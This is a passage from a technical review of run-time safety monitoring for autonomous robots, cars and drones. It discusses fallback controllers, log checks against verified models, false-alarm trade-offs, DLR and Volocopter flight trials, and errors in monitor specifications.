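| 1.5 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

The delay includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the message transmission, the monitor's computation and the response of the brakes. A scanner that takes ten readings a second can add 0.1 s by itself, so making the monitor a millisecond faster would make little difference here. If the person walks toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 1.65 m during the 0.1 s delay and the one second of braking, and D rises from 1.40 to 3.05 m.

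A larger D causes more needless stops. If a worker is standing at a shelf 1.7 m to the side of the robot's path, a monitor that triggers at 1.4 m lets the robot pass, but one that triggers at 2.0 m stops it. Taking the direction of travel into account would avoid many of these stops, but the monitor would have to predict where people will walk.

### Switching to a trusted fallback

Braking isn't always safe, since a robot that stops in the middle of a road may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The *Simplex architecture*, the classic design for run-time assurance, allows other fallbacks. It combines a capable but unproved main controller, a simpler fallback controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback only has to maintain or recover safety,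 not match the main controller's abilities.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply the design to a parcel robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s that must stay within 1 m of its path on a sidewalk. For each fallback controller, they compute in advance a *region of attraction*. Here, that is the set of positions and headings from which the fallback provably brings the robot back to its path without breaking the 1 m limit. In each control cycle:

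1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the robot's state after that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the region of at least one fallback, the robot carries out the command, and the module stores which fallback qualified.
4. If not, the most recently stored fallback takes over.

The last step is safe because the check in the previous cycle showed that this fallback could recover from the robot's current state. The main controller regains control once the robot is well inside a small region around the path, a margin that prevents rapid switching back and forth.

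Regions that are too small cause needless switches, just as feasible sets that are too small cause false alarms in predictive monitoring. Proofs tend to produce small regions because a single region has to be valid for every bend in every path. Jäger and colleagues therefore compute a region for each range of curvatures and, while the vehicle is driving, combine only those that apply to the stretch ahead. Using several fallbacks also helps, because any one of them can justify letting the main controller continue. Deciding whether to switch took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

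Other designs avoid a hard switch. A *safety filter* changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe, but near the safety boundary it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. A *blending* architecture mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the trusted controller more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues object that blending is hard to prove safe because the commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command can send the robot straight toward it.

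Jäger and colleagues first tested their module in a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs, where predicting one step ahead was enough. They then used the Gazebo simulator, which adds effects that the equations leave out, to find out how far ahead the module has to predict under more realistic conditions. The architecture kept the robot within its limit when they injected faults.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to whole missions. It checks whether a high-level command would still allow a vehicle to complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, since a command can make the mission impossible even if it passes every collision check.

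### Checking Autoware logs against a proved model

A proof about a model applies to a real program only while the program behaves like the model. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, uses an offline monitor to check whether Autoware, open-source driving software built on ROS 2, behaves like a verified model. Ishii first proved that a simplified vehicle steering toward a waypoint stays in a narrow band around the arc to that waypoint, and that some sequence of controls will bring it there at about the right speed. The monitor then checks the proof's assumptions at each step of Autoware's logs. For example, acceleration must stay within 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the vehicle must have enough distance left to reach the target speed.

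Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators. One uses basic equations of motion, and the other, AWSIM, includes a physics engine. A script cut the logs into overlapping windows, each of which lasted until the vehicle reached or missed its first target waypoint. This gave at least 2,651 windows in the basic simulator and 1,972 in AWSIM. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

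| Outcome | Basic simulator | AWSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting conditions not met, so no judgment | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All assumptions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All assumptions held, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Assumption violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Assumption violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row is the main result. At every tolerance Ishii tried, a vehicle that met all the assumptions reached its target. The fourth row contains the false alarms, which are rare at this setting but depend heavily on the tolerance. When Ishii allowed a speed error of 3.2 m/s, they rose to 4.5% and 6.4% of windows and made up more than half of all alarms in each simulator.

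The zero in the third row doesn't cover the worst runs. The analysis excludes 7 tasks in the basic simulator and 19 in AWSIM because planning or control failures left them without logs.

Ishii says the check is light enough to run online, and its structure supports this. Each assumption concerns only the current state, waypoint and command, so the monitor never has to wait for later events. Only the evaluation needs the rest of the window, because it compares the verdict with whether the vehicle reached the waypoint. Ishii leaves enforcement to future work. Enforcement would require knowing how long before a miss the first violated assumption appears, which the percentages don't include.

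### A collision probability in CARLA

Quansah and Bonnah let their monitor, SENTIL, trigger interventions. They timed it on a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the city simulator CARLA. The car had to keep its sideways error below 0.3 m, stay more than 5 m from obstacles, and have at least a 99% chance of avoiding a collision over the next 10 s.

To estimate such a probability, SENTIL generates many variations of the sensor data from a model of the sensors' errors and evaluates the formula on each one. The estimate is the share of variations that satisfy the formula. For an estimate that is within ε of the model's true probability with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

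N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

variations. At 95% confidence, 738 variations are enough for an error of 0.05, and an error of 0.01 takes 18,445.

The test was a single 15-minute drive of 8.2 km. After 347 s, at a crowded intersection, the car was still within its 0.3 m limit, but the estimated chance of avoiding a collision fell to 94% because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The alarm triggered an intervention that slowed the car and widened its sideways margin, and the estimate rose back above 99% within 1.8 s.

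The probabilistic requirement therefore detected a risk that the lane-keeping rule would have missed. But Quansah and Bonnah don't report a run without the intervention, and a single one would be weak evidence, because if the 6% risk was right, the car would still have got through unharmed about 94 times out of 100. Testing the estimate would take hundreds of reruns of the same intersection. More variations wouldn't help, because the bound covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the model of the sensors or of the pedestrians.

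### Judging requirements from images

All these monitors take numerical inputs such as distance and speed, which a robot that relies on cameras may not have. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a neural network to estimate robustness margins directly from images, for requirements about the recent past such as "the way ahead has been clear for the last four steps". They compare two designs. The *rolling* monitor estimates seven current margins, stores them and combines them over time as an ordinary STL monitor would. The *semantic* monitor directly estimates 70 combined values at once.

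Because the estimates contain errors, the monitor needs a safety margin of its own. Hoxha and colleagues set it by *conformal calibration*. For a single requirement, the procedure is roughly:

1. Run the network on episodes that it wasn't trained on and for which the true margins are available.
2. Pick a random moment in each episode and record how far the estimate was above the true margin, or zero if it wasn't.
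3. Sort these errors. For a 90% guarantee with 1,000 episodes, take the 901st smallest and call it q.
4. In use, subtract q from every estimate. If the result is still at least zero, report "safe". Otherwise, report "uncertain".

If the next episode comes from the same source as the calibration episodes, its error is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. The error therefore exceeds q at most about 10% of the time, however good or bad the network is. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if the robot encounters fog and the calibration episodes had none.

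In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, the semantic monitor did better than the rolling monitor on long time windows. For a 16-step requirement that was always satisfied, it certified 87.4% of moments as safe, compared with 60.0% for the rolling monitor. The rolling monitor's q must cover the worst error at any step in the window, so q grows as the window gets longer.

Hoxha and colleagues also used 567 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo, each 8.8 s long. The network received small bird's-eye drawings made from the recorded data instead of camera frames, so the test covers real traffic but not camera problems such as glare or a dirty lens. The table shows two of the requirements. The values in its last column are approximate and derived from the published rates. "Whole episode" means a stronger guarantee that holds at every moment of an episode with 90% probability.

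| Requirement | Monitor and guarantee | Unsafe moments certified as safe | Safe moments left uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied 96% of the time | Semantic, random moment | 31.9% | 13% |
| | Rolling, random moment | 10.4% | 26% |
| | Semantic, whole episode | 0% | 46% |
| Satisfied 62% of the time | Semantic, random moment | 7.4% | 52% |
| | Rolling, random moment | 1.4% | 75% |
| | Semantic, whole episode | 0% | 93% |

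The first row shows that a 90% guarantee can mean little for safety. The guarantee is an average over all moments, and only 4% of them were unsafe, so the monitor could miss almost a third of the unsafe moments while 98.5% of its "safe" verdicts were correct. The stronger guarantee eliminated the misses in this test, but a car that slowed down at every "uncertain" verdict would make little progress under the second requirement.

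*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) monitors camera images rather than physical quantities. An existing image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from those of reference images. In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper isn't holding, and a distance above 0.409 counts as a grasp. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the fourth frame violates the rule "the object is never grasped".

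On a simulated navigation task, conformal calibration of the threshold for detecting that a goal had been reached raised recall, the share of real events that the monitor recognized, from 0.83 to 0.93. Precision, the share of its reports that were correct, fell from 0.87 to 0.79, and the extra false reports claimed success that hadn't happened. Exchanging precision for recall makes more sense for a predicate such as "an obstacle is near", so an engineer should decide which to favor separately for each predicate.

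Kapoor and colleagues also tested their monitor on recordings of real robot arms performing five tasks. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. The monitor got the order of the phases right in four of the five episodes and failed in the one where the phases looked too similar.

### False alarms and missed collisions

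Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compare four monitors at the same false-alarm rate, which makes the trade-off easier to see. They ran Apollo in CARLA through highway scenarios in which other cars cut in, and through an intersection without protected turns. Each monitor had to warn of a collision within the next 3 s:

- *Time to collision* uses only the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
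- *Responsibility-sensitive safety* compares the gaps between vehicles with a formula for safe distances.
- *SelfOracle* is a network that reconstructs camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of trouble.
- *FusionMonitor*, their own, is a network trained on the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it would raise false alarms on 5% or 1% of frames in safe runs. The table gives the share of frames in the last 3 s before a collision that each monitor flagged:

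| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |

On the highway, about four in five warnings from even the best monitor, FusionMonitor, are false. Out of 1,000 frames, about 27 fall within the 3 s before a collision, and FusionMonitor flags 13 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 973, or 49, so about 13 of its 62 warnings are correct, in line with the reported precision of 20.4%. Some of the false warnings may just be early, since a warning 4 s before a real crash counts as false.

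A 5% false-warning rate is also too high for a car that brakes at every warning. The data contain about 59 frames for each 3 s before a collision, or roughly 20 a second, so a 5% rate means an average of one false warning per second of safe driving.

The usual remedy is to act only after several warnings in a row. With a single warning, SelfOracle detected 97.3% of the highway collisions and FusionMonitor 81.3%. When Cheng and colleagues required ten consecutive warnings, these rates fell to 12.0% and 34.7%. At the intersection, FusionMonitor still detected 72.1%.

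Ten frames also take half a second. Cheng and colleagues took the 3 s horizon from studies of seat-belt tensioners and caution that it may not leave enough time to intervene. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 s to stop. Even if the first warning comes 3 s before the crash, the ten frames and the braking leave only about 0.2 s for everything else, including the brakes' response.

### What would have happened otherwise

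Cheng and colleagues let every run continue until it ended or the car crashed, so they could compare each warning with what followed. That comparison is no longer possible once a monitor can brake the car. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary.

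They distinguish two cases. If the monitor lets a command through and nothing else intervenes, later data show whether that was right. If the monitor intervenes, an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. In one entry of their made-up log, a car is traveling at 14.9 m/s and closing on an object 23.1 m ahead at 7.5 m/s. The monitor intervenes, and according to the reconstruction, it was right to do so. In another entry, the car's speed is 14.8 m/s, the distance is 22.4 m and the closing speed is 7.3 m/s, but the same decision is labeled a false alarm. The time to collision is about 3.1 s in both, so the label depends entirely on the reconstruction.

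Logs recorded without any intervention have the opposite problem. An offline monitor can use them to find when an online monitor would first have raised an alarm and how long before the violation that was. An intervention at that point would have changed the run, so the rest of the log does not show what would have happened. If the warehouse robot had braked 1.4 m from someone, that person might have waited, walked on or stepped around it into the path of another robot. Counting the later alarms in the log would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often the robot would have stopped.

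In a simulator, engineers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. Salako and Muhammad cite Terrosi and colleagues, who record simulated runs and replay them with the monitor on. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes similar paired runs for a simulated self-driving car, which show which failures the monitor prevented and which of its interventions were unnecessary. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: *safety gain* (the improvement over the system without the monitor), *residual hazard* (the remaining danger compared with an ideal system) and *availability cost* (the loss of service).

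Suppose 100 warehouse scenarios produce 10 collisions without a monitor. With the monitor, 3 of these collisions still happen, and a sudden stop causes a new one when a second robot runs into the first. Counted in collisions, the safety gain is 6 and the residual hazard is 4. If the monitor also stops the robot in 20 runs that would have ended safely, those stops add to the availability cost. The detection rate alone would not include the new collision or the 20 stops.

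Paltrinieri and Ferrando's manipulator study is a small example of paired runs. In the box scenario, the box falls in the run without the monitor, which shows the harm directly. In the other scenario, the arm moves during the drive when there is no monitor, but the robot still continues toward its destination. That pair shows that the monitor enforced the rule, but it does not show that breaking the rule would have caused damage.

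The accuracy of a replay depends on how well the simulator models other people's reactions. If simulated people keep to their recorded paths, one may walk into a robot that has just stopped, and the collision will be wrongly attributed to the monitor when a real person would have avoided it. If they dodge too skillfully, the replay will miss collisions that a sudden stop would cause. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Schwall and colleagues on public-road data that also models the altered responses of other road users, but they warn that any such reconstruction depends on its model and may not be definitive.

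Vehicle dynamics also affect the results. Ishii ran the same software on the same tasks in both simulators. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, 63.9% of the windows in the basic simulator met every assumption and reached the target, compared with 43.7% in AWSIM.

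## Flight tests, field trials and developers' reports

A simulator produces only the sensor faults and delays that someone programmed into it. Trials on physical machines also include faults and delays that nobody programmed, but they are so expensive that few are run and most are short. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published an unusually long series of such trials. Its researchers started with flight logs, then used a test rig, and then put monitors on aircraft.

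### From flight logs to a test rig

Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2017), describe the first year of this work. They interviewed the engineers responsible for each component of ARTIS, DLR's family of unmanned research aircraft, and wrote specifications with them in Lola, the predecessor of RTLola. Three of the checks were:

- *GPS jumps*: the distance between two successive GPS positions may exceed the distance flown, according to the measured speed, by at most 1 m.
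- *Steady flight*: a new flight phase begins when the speed has varied by no more than 1 m/s for 3 s.
- *Landing*: the aircraft is on the ground within 20 s of starting to land.

The first check catches sudden jumps but not steady drift. The monitor received 50 readings a second, so an aircraft flying at 10 m/s moved 0.2 m between readings. A 1.3 m jump in the GPS position would raise an alarm. An error that grew by 0.5 m per reading would not, although the GPS position would be off by 25 m after one second.

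Adolf and colleagues first ran the specifications offline, on logs of simulated flights lasting up to 15 minutes. An ordinary dual-core computer processed the logs within seconds and used less than 1.5 MB of memory. The team could also find suitable thresholds by running the monitors over whole sets of logs before running any monitors online.

In the online tests, a real flight computer flew simulated missions on a test rig. The monitors shared its processor with the flight software and took their data from the logging interface, so they might have slowed the software down. The navigation, control and mission software each ran 50 times a second without monitoring, and still averaged 50.0 with all three monitors on. When the monitors processed readings in bursts of 100, the averages rose slightly, to between 50.1 and 50.3. The team got some of these figures on the effects of online monitoring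 by analyzing the logs offline.

Such averages can hide single delays. If the control software stalled once for 0.1 s in a ten-minute flight, it would miss 5 of its 30,000 cycles, and the average would still round to 50.0 Hz.

### A monitor on its own chip

Baumeister and colleagues moved the monitor to an FPGA on superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter, so that it wouldn't compete with the flight software at all. They tested the chip by replaying logs from past missions. A computer identical to the one on the aircraft ran the control software and read sensor data from a log at the original rate, so the monitor received its input as it would in flight. This setup combines online and offline monitoring, since an online monitor reads a trace whose ending the engineers already know. Because the monitor can't influence the outcome, the replay can test whether it detects a problem but not whether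 it would help prevent one.

The first log came from a reconnaissance mission in which the helicopter repeatedly crossed the boundary of its permitted area, known as a *geofence*. The monitor detected all twelve crossings. The second log came from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard. Reflected satellite signals caused errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the GPS receiver's speed readings. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS data alone and another 36 because the GPS and motion sensor readings did not match.

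Many of the 149 alarms had the same cause, such as too few satellites in range, so they don't represent 149 separate faults. A pilot would probably prefer one message to dozens. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for flights with healthy sensors. The monitor caught all twelve fence crossings, but twelve is a small sample. Even if the crossings were independent, a monitor that missed 22% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all twelve. These crossings weren't independent, because they came from one flight and one fence.

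When the paper appeared in 2020, the chip's flight test was scheduled but had not yet taken place. Schirmer, who integrated the hardware, writes in the 2026 thesis that the chip later flew on superARTIS and that the flight validated the geofence specification. The detection counts come from the replays, not from this flight.

### What happens after a geofence alarm

Whenever a new position arrives, the geofence monitor draws a line from the previous position to the new one and checks whether that line crosses any side of the fence.

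Deliberately ending real flights is costly, so Schirmer tested the response to an alarm in simulation, using three designs from a DLR project on cargo aircraft carrying up to a ton. When the aircraft crossed the fence, the gyrocopter cut its engine and spiraled down on its freely turning rotor, while the two fixed-wing designs opened parachutes. Each had to reach the ground within a buffer zone outside the fence, which was 1,200 m wide for the gyrocopter and 400 m for the others. The simulations varied the altitude, the wind (up to 12.4 m/s) and whether the aircraft was turning or flying straight when it crossed the fence.

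The parachutes always kept both fixed-wing aircraft inside their buffer. The gyrocopter overshot its much wider buffer in some runs with strong winds, mainly when it flew straight at the fence with a tailwind. The monitor's verdict was correct in those runs too, but the response was too slow. Schirmer suggests a wider buffer or a ban on flying in such winds. Engineers here used an online monitor during development to find where its own threshold should be.

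A real flight tested a different pair of rules on a six-rotor drone sent to ten waypoints in order. The drone had to stay within 10 m of the planned path and come within 5 m of each waypoint in no more than 30 s. It stayed within 10 m of the path until the mission ended, but it reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 m of the last one.

Schirmer concludes that the monitor works as intended, but neither of the two alarms necessarily means that the drone did anything wrong. The same 30 s limit applied to every leg, so at 5 m/s the drone would exceed it on any leg much longer than 150 m, even if it flew exactly as planned. At the last waypoint, the autopilot ended the mission as though the drone had arrived, so the autopilot and the monitor probably used different definitions of arrival.

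### Checking the conditions for a neural network

The waypoint test was part of a campaign of twelve flights in October 2022, which Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. In the scenario, an air taxi must not land while people are on the landing site. A neural network processed images from a downward-facing camera to detect people, and the tests used mannequins in place of real people.

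A network like this is reliable only in conditions similar to those in its training images. The monitors therefore checked the conditions, and a safety switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if all of them were acceptable. The team deliberately broke several of the limits:

| Condition | Permitted range | What the monitor used | Flights outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
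| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | GPS altitude and a terrain map | One each at 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Velocity from a flight controller | Two at 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of straight down | The aircraft's orientation | Two with the camera tilted 45° |
| Image quality | Similar to the training images | Brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges | One with three layers of tape over the lens |

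Another monitor correctly tracked the drone as it moved between four overlapping geofences. The flights produced 6,993 images. One flight ended after two minutes because of a power problem.

The camera row shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of data. A monitor that receives only the drone's orientation can detect that the drone is leaning, but not that the camera is mounted at the wrong angle. The trace of a level flight with a tilted camera satisfies the rule unless an engineer enters the new mounting angle.

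Torens and colleagues measured how far each image was from the training images and rejected those beyond a cutoff. A stricter cutoff should make the remaining detections more reliable, but it also leaves the aircraft without a usable detection for more of the time. An air taxi that needs a trustworthy image before landing could wait a long time in haze.

The team labeled 587 randomly chosen images by hand to judge the network's performance. They conclude only that monitoring the conditions can support both performance and safety. The setup was not yet certifiable. The network and its monitors ran on the same computer, although Torens and colleagues note that independent hardware is important for certification. A second flight controller supplied the monitors with data because the software needed for this was not stable enough to fly the aircraft.

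### Cross-checking people against LiDAR

Even when every condition is met, the network can mistake an object for a person. DLR therefore also tested a monitor that checks each detection against a second sensor. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the test in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, a paper from 2025. The aircraft was a drone of up to 15.5 kg with a camera and a LiDAR, and a human pilot could take control at any time. The check worked as follows:

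1. About three times a second, the network drew a box around each person it found in the camera image.
2. About twenty times a second, a conventional image-processing program looked for blobs, which are compact objects that stand out, in the LiDAR's depth image.
3. The monitor, running on board, converted each blob's position into camera coordinates and remembered it for 200 ms.
4. If a blob lay entirely inside a box, the monitor confirmed the detection. Otherwise it marked the detection as false.
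5. The ground station displayed confirmed boxes in cyan and rejected ones in pink.

The paper illustrates the results with two images, one in which the monitor confirmed two mannequins and one in which it rejected a detection with no matching object. The images show that the check works in flight, but two examples are too few to tell how often it is right.

The monitor examines only the boxes that the network produces, so it can remove false detections but can never find a person the network missed. For a landing aircraft, missing a person is more dangerous than a false detection, and the monitor could even cause this error. Suppose the network correctly draws a box from pixel 100 to pixel 140, and the LiDAR detects the same person as a blob centered on pixel 120 with a radius of 22. The blob extends from 98 to 142, slightly beyond the box on both sides, so the monitor would reject a correct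 detection. Baumeister and colleagues plan to measure the overlap instead, which should help with such cases.

The coordinate conversion formula is accurate only within a certain range of altitudes. Outside that range, blobs would appear in the wrong place and the monitor could reject correct detections. A second monitor is therefore needed to check the altitude, much as the warehouse robot's distance rule needs a monitor for its scanner.

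The trial mainly examined how much effort it took to connect the monitor to the drone's software. The autopilot exposed more than 50 ROS 2 topics, and the new adapter automatically generated the code to read them. The team generated this code during ground tests and froze it before the flight.

### Volocopter: one specification, four integrations

Connecting the monitor was also the main difficulty at Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric multi-rotor aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) report on three years of work with the company in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*. The test flights used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg over 40 km. The team took monitors through four settings:

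| Setting | Where the events came from | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log analysis | A table of recorded values | Wrong verdicts on traces known to be good or bad |
| Software simulation | A simulator or a simplified replay | Problems with timing and the order of events |
| Hardware test | A replay on the aircraft's own hardware | Effects of limited computing power and real delays |
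| Test flight | Live messages over a network | Effects of the aircraft, the ground station and the surroundings |

The specification had to stay the same throughout, because changing it after the log analysis would have invalidated the evidence that it was correct. The surrounding code still had to change, since a recorded table and a live message stream arrive in different formats. The team added a layer between the aircraft and the monitor, with one part that fetches each event and another that converts it. When it starts, the layer also checks that the aircraft supplies every signal the specification needs. When the hardware changed, as it often did at a fast-moving startup, the engineers only had to adapt this layer.

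One specification checked whether a remote-control system from an outside supplier switched to the backup within 200 ms of losing its connection to the main controller. Such a check can serve as an acceptance test, and its results can later be submitted to the aviation authority as evidence. Another specification compared the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast with those from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.

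A third specification detected flight phases, such as standing on the ground with the rotors running. The sensors reported at different rates, so the monitor calculated how often each condition had held during the last second instead of comparing the latest values. This avoids many false mismatches, but the monitor may detect a real change up to about a second late, which does no harm when analyzing a log.

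Every specification ran in at least two settings, but not all ran in a flight test. During the flight test, the monitor ran online in the ground station, not on board, and reported to the remote pilot. It could not intervene, and Baumeister and colleagues leave automatic responses to future work. The paper is good evidence that one specification can serve both online and offline monitoring, but it doesn't count detections or false alarms, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitors performed in either mode.

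### Trials on other machines

Researchers outside DLR have tested monitors on other kinds of machines. The monitoring tool R2U2 ran on NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut2, using spare capacity on an FPGA the robot already had. It distinguished between different faults in the knee joints, which is more useful than a general alarm because a drifting sensor and a blocked leg call for different responses. R2U2's developers also replayed recorded data from NASA's Swift, an unmanned aircraft, to estimate what an online monitor would have caught. Like the DLR replays, this estimate covers only detection.

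Quansah and Bonnah tested SENTIL, their probabilistic monitor, for two hours on the road and showed that it can run outside the laboratory on a computer as small as a Raspberry Pi 4. However, two hours is too short to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms. Even if it raised none in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 40 minutes. If each false alarm caused an emergency stop, a driver would soon switch the monitor off.

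A longer trial would narrow that range. In most of these trials, though, the people who built the monitor also chose the faults, and they tend to choose faults that their tool can express. Schirmer and Torens, for example, co-wrote all five DLR and Volocopter papers above. This continuity helped them improve the tools from one trial to the next, but it also means that nobody has yet shown that an engineering team without their expertise would get similar results.

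### Errors in the specifications

A monitor that runs correctly can still give the wrong verdict if its specification is wrong. Replaying the log through the same specification won't reveal the mistake, because the offline monitor will repeat it.

Schirmer built a tool called SpecVerifier to find such errors before a monitor runs. The engineer adds *assumptions* about the inputs, such as "fuel never increases", and *assertions* about the outputs, such as "once the low-fuel warning is on, it stays on". The tool translates the specification into logical formulas and uses an automated solver to search for a run that satisfies the assumptions but breaks an assertion. If the solver finds one, the engineer gets it as a counterexample.

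A trace can have any length, so the tool uses induction rather than checking every trace. It first checks short traces, including those where the specification refers to readings from before the start and has to use default values. It then proves that if the assertions held at the preceding steps, they also hold at the next one, and checks the end of the trace separately. In Schirmer's tests, the solver answered every query within seconds.

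Schirmer applied SpecVerifier to ten specifications based on the earlier interviews with DLR engineers. Their authors had tested them on logs and in simulations and considered them correct. The tool found errors in four and an ambiguity in a fifth:

| Specification | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Motion sensor | A wrong default value and a possible division by zero |
| Navigation | A missing absolute value |
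| Flight control | Wrong threshold comparisons |
| Mission management | A missing condition and a wrong default value |
| Choice between two distance sensors | In a tie, both count as the more trustworthy |

The flight control error concerned the fuel gauge. The specification was supposed to warn when the remaining fuel fell below 50%, 25% and 10%, but it calculated

fuel level = (fuel at start − fuel now) / fuel at start,

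which is the share already used. With 95 of 100 liters left, the result is 0.05, so the monitor reports that fuel is below 10%. With 5 liters left, the result is 0.95 and no warning condition holds. SpecVerifier found the error because the warnings switched off as the fuel ran down, which broke the assertion that they stay on.

The flight-phase specification that Adolf and colleagues published in 2017 contains almost the same formula, with the same comparisons. They had validated their specifications on logs of known test runs, so checking the verdicts on a few logs evidently isn't enough, even for a one-line calculation.

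The motion sensor's wrong default value is a subtler error. The specification reported a frozen sensor when six successive readings were equal, and it used 0.0 for any readings missing at the start. If the first real reading was exactly 0.0, it matched the five default values, and the monitor immediately reported a frozen sensor. A log that starts with any other value would not reveal the error.

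SpecVerifier can only check the assertions that someone has written. If nobody had stated that fuel warnings must persist, the tool would have accepted the faulty gauge. It also sometimes rejects a correct specification, because the induction step covers values that could never occur in a real run. An engineer then has to work out whether the counterexample is genuine.

The assumptions can fail in flight too. Schirmer therefore also generates monitors that check the assumptions and start checking the assertions only when an assumption fails. On logs of ten million events, these monitors needed up to 64% less processing time than checking everything when all the assumptions held, and up to 34% more when every event violated them.

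An engineer who finds an error in a specification after an offline check can correct it and rerun the check on the same log. If the error has already caused a false alarm that made an online monitor open a parachute, correcting it helps only later flights. This is a good reason to try a specification on logs first, as DLR and Volocopter did.

### What developers report

Adolf and colleagues describe writing the specifications as "extremely difficult and expensive" but call the benefits for debugging, testing and documentation immense. They didn't measure the hours spent or saved, so it's hard to say whether the benefits outweigh the effort. They report that developers adapted easily to building complex calculations from simpler ones. The developers also wanted features that the language lacked, including trigonometric functions for working with GPS coordinates and a more convenient way to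 describe a system that moves between named states.

Schirmer reports that the geofence calculation is simple in principle, but the special treatment needed for vertical and parallel lines made the specification much longer and harder to read. The permitted area also changes from one operation to the next, so someone has to keep rewriting the specification. Schirmer's solution was FencyCreator, a program that generates the specification from the map file operators already prepare for the authorities. The program also warns if the safety buffers are so wide that they cut a narrow area into separate pieces, which would leave the aircraft with no permitted route to its destination.

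These are the experiences of a few teams working closely with the language's inventors. Caldas and colleagues used a wider range of sources for their 20 guidelines on monitoring and field-testing ROS robots. They reviewed the research literature and searched the code of existing ROS applications for examples. They then asked in two questionnaires, which received 55 answers, whether the guidelines were clear, useful and applicable.

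That process makes the guidelines less likely to reflect the habits of a single laboratory. The answers are still opinions about the advice and don't measure its effects. Every reader may think it obviously useful to build in an interface for logging, for example, but researchers would have to compare robots built with and without one to learn whether it helps teams find more faults or find them sooner.

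## Records from deployed fleets and the reliability claims they support

A field trial of a few hours is very unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs. A fleet in daily service makes that many runs under uncontrolled conditions, and engineers can analyze the records together. This is offline monitoring on a larger scale. The results come too late to affect the recorded runs, but engineers can use them to change all later runs.

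Suppose a warehouse's robots make 40,000 deliveries a month. One month, with software version A, 12 deliveries take longer than 60 s. The next month, with version B, 27 do. If the two versions were equally likely to deliver late, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 40, so the engineers have reason to suspect version B, provided the two months were otherwise alike. They could not have learned this from any single verdict, because both versions sometimes deliver late.

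Records can also show a decline before it causes many failures. If worn wheels lengthen the average delivery from 41 to 52 s over a year, the average margin against a 60 s deadline falls from 19 to 8 s, but most deliveries still meet the deadline and an online monitor reports few violations. An online monitor could store its margins for someone to average later, but only for the rules it was running at the time. With complete logs, engineers can apply a rule they wrote today to last year's runs.

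### Violations, crashes and complaints

Most public statistics about driverless vehicles count events that someone noticed, rather than violations found by checking traces against specifications. These events include crashes, complaints and *disengagements*, in which a test driver or the system itself ends automated driving.

| What analysts count | Who or what has to notice it | What the count leaves out |
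| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | The people involved, or the vehicle | Dangerous behavior that happened to end well |
| Disengagements | A test driver or the system | Errors that the driver tolerated or didn't see |
| Complaints and police citations | A witness, an officer or a camera | Everything that nobody saw |
| Violations in traces | A program | Rules that nobody wrote down, and facts that the sensors missed |

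A nervous test driver disengages the same software more often than a relaxed one. Crash counts have the advantage of needing no formal specification and not relying on the vehicle's own perception of its surroundings.

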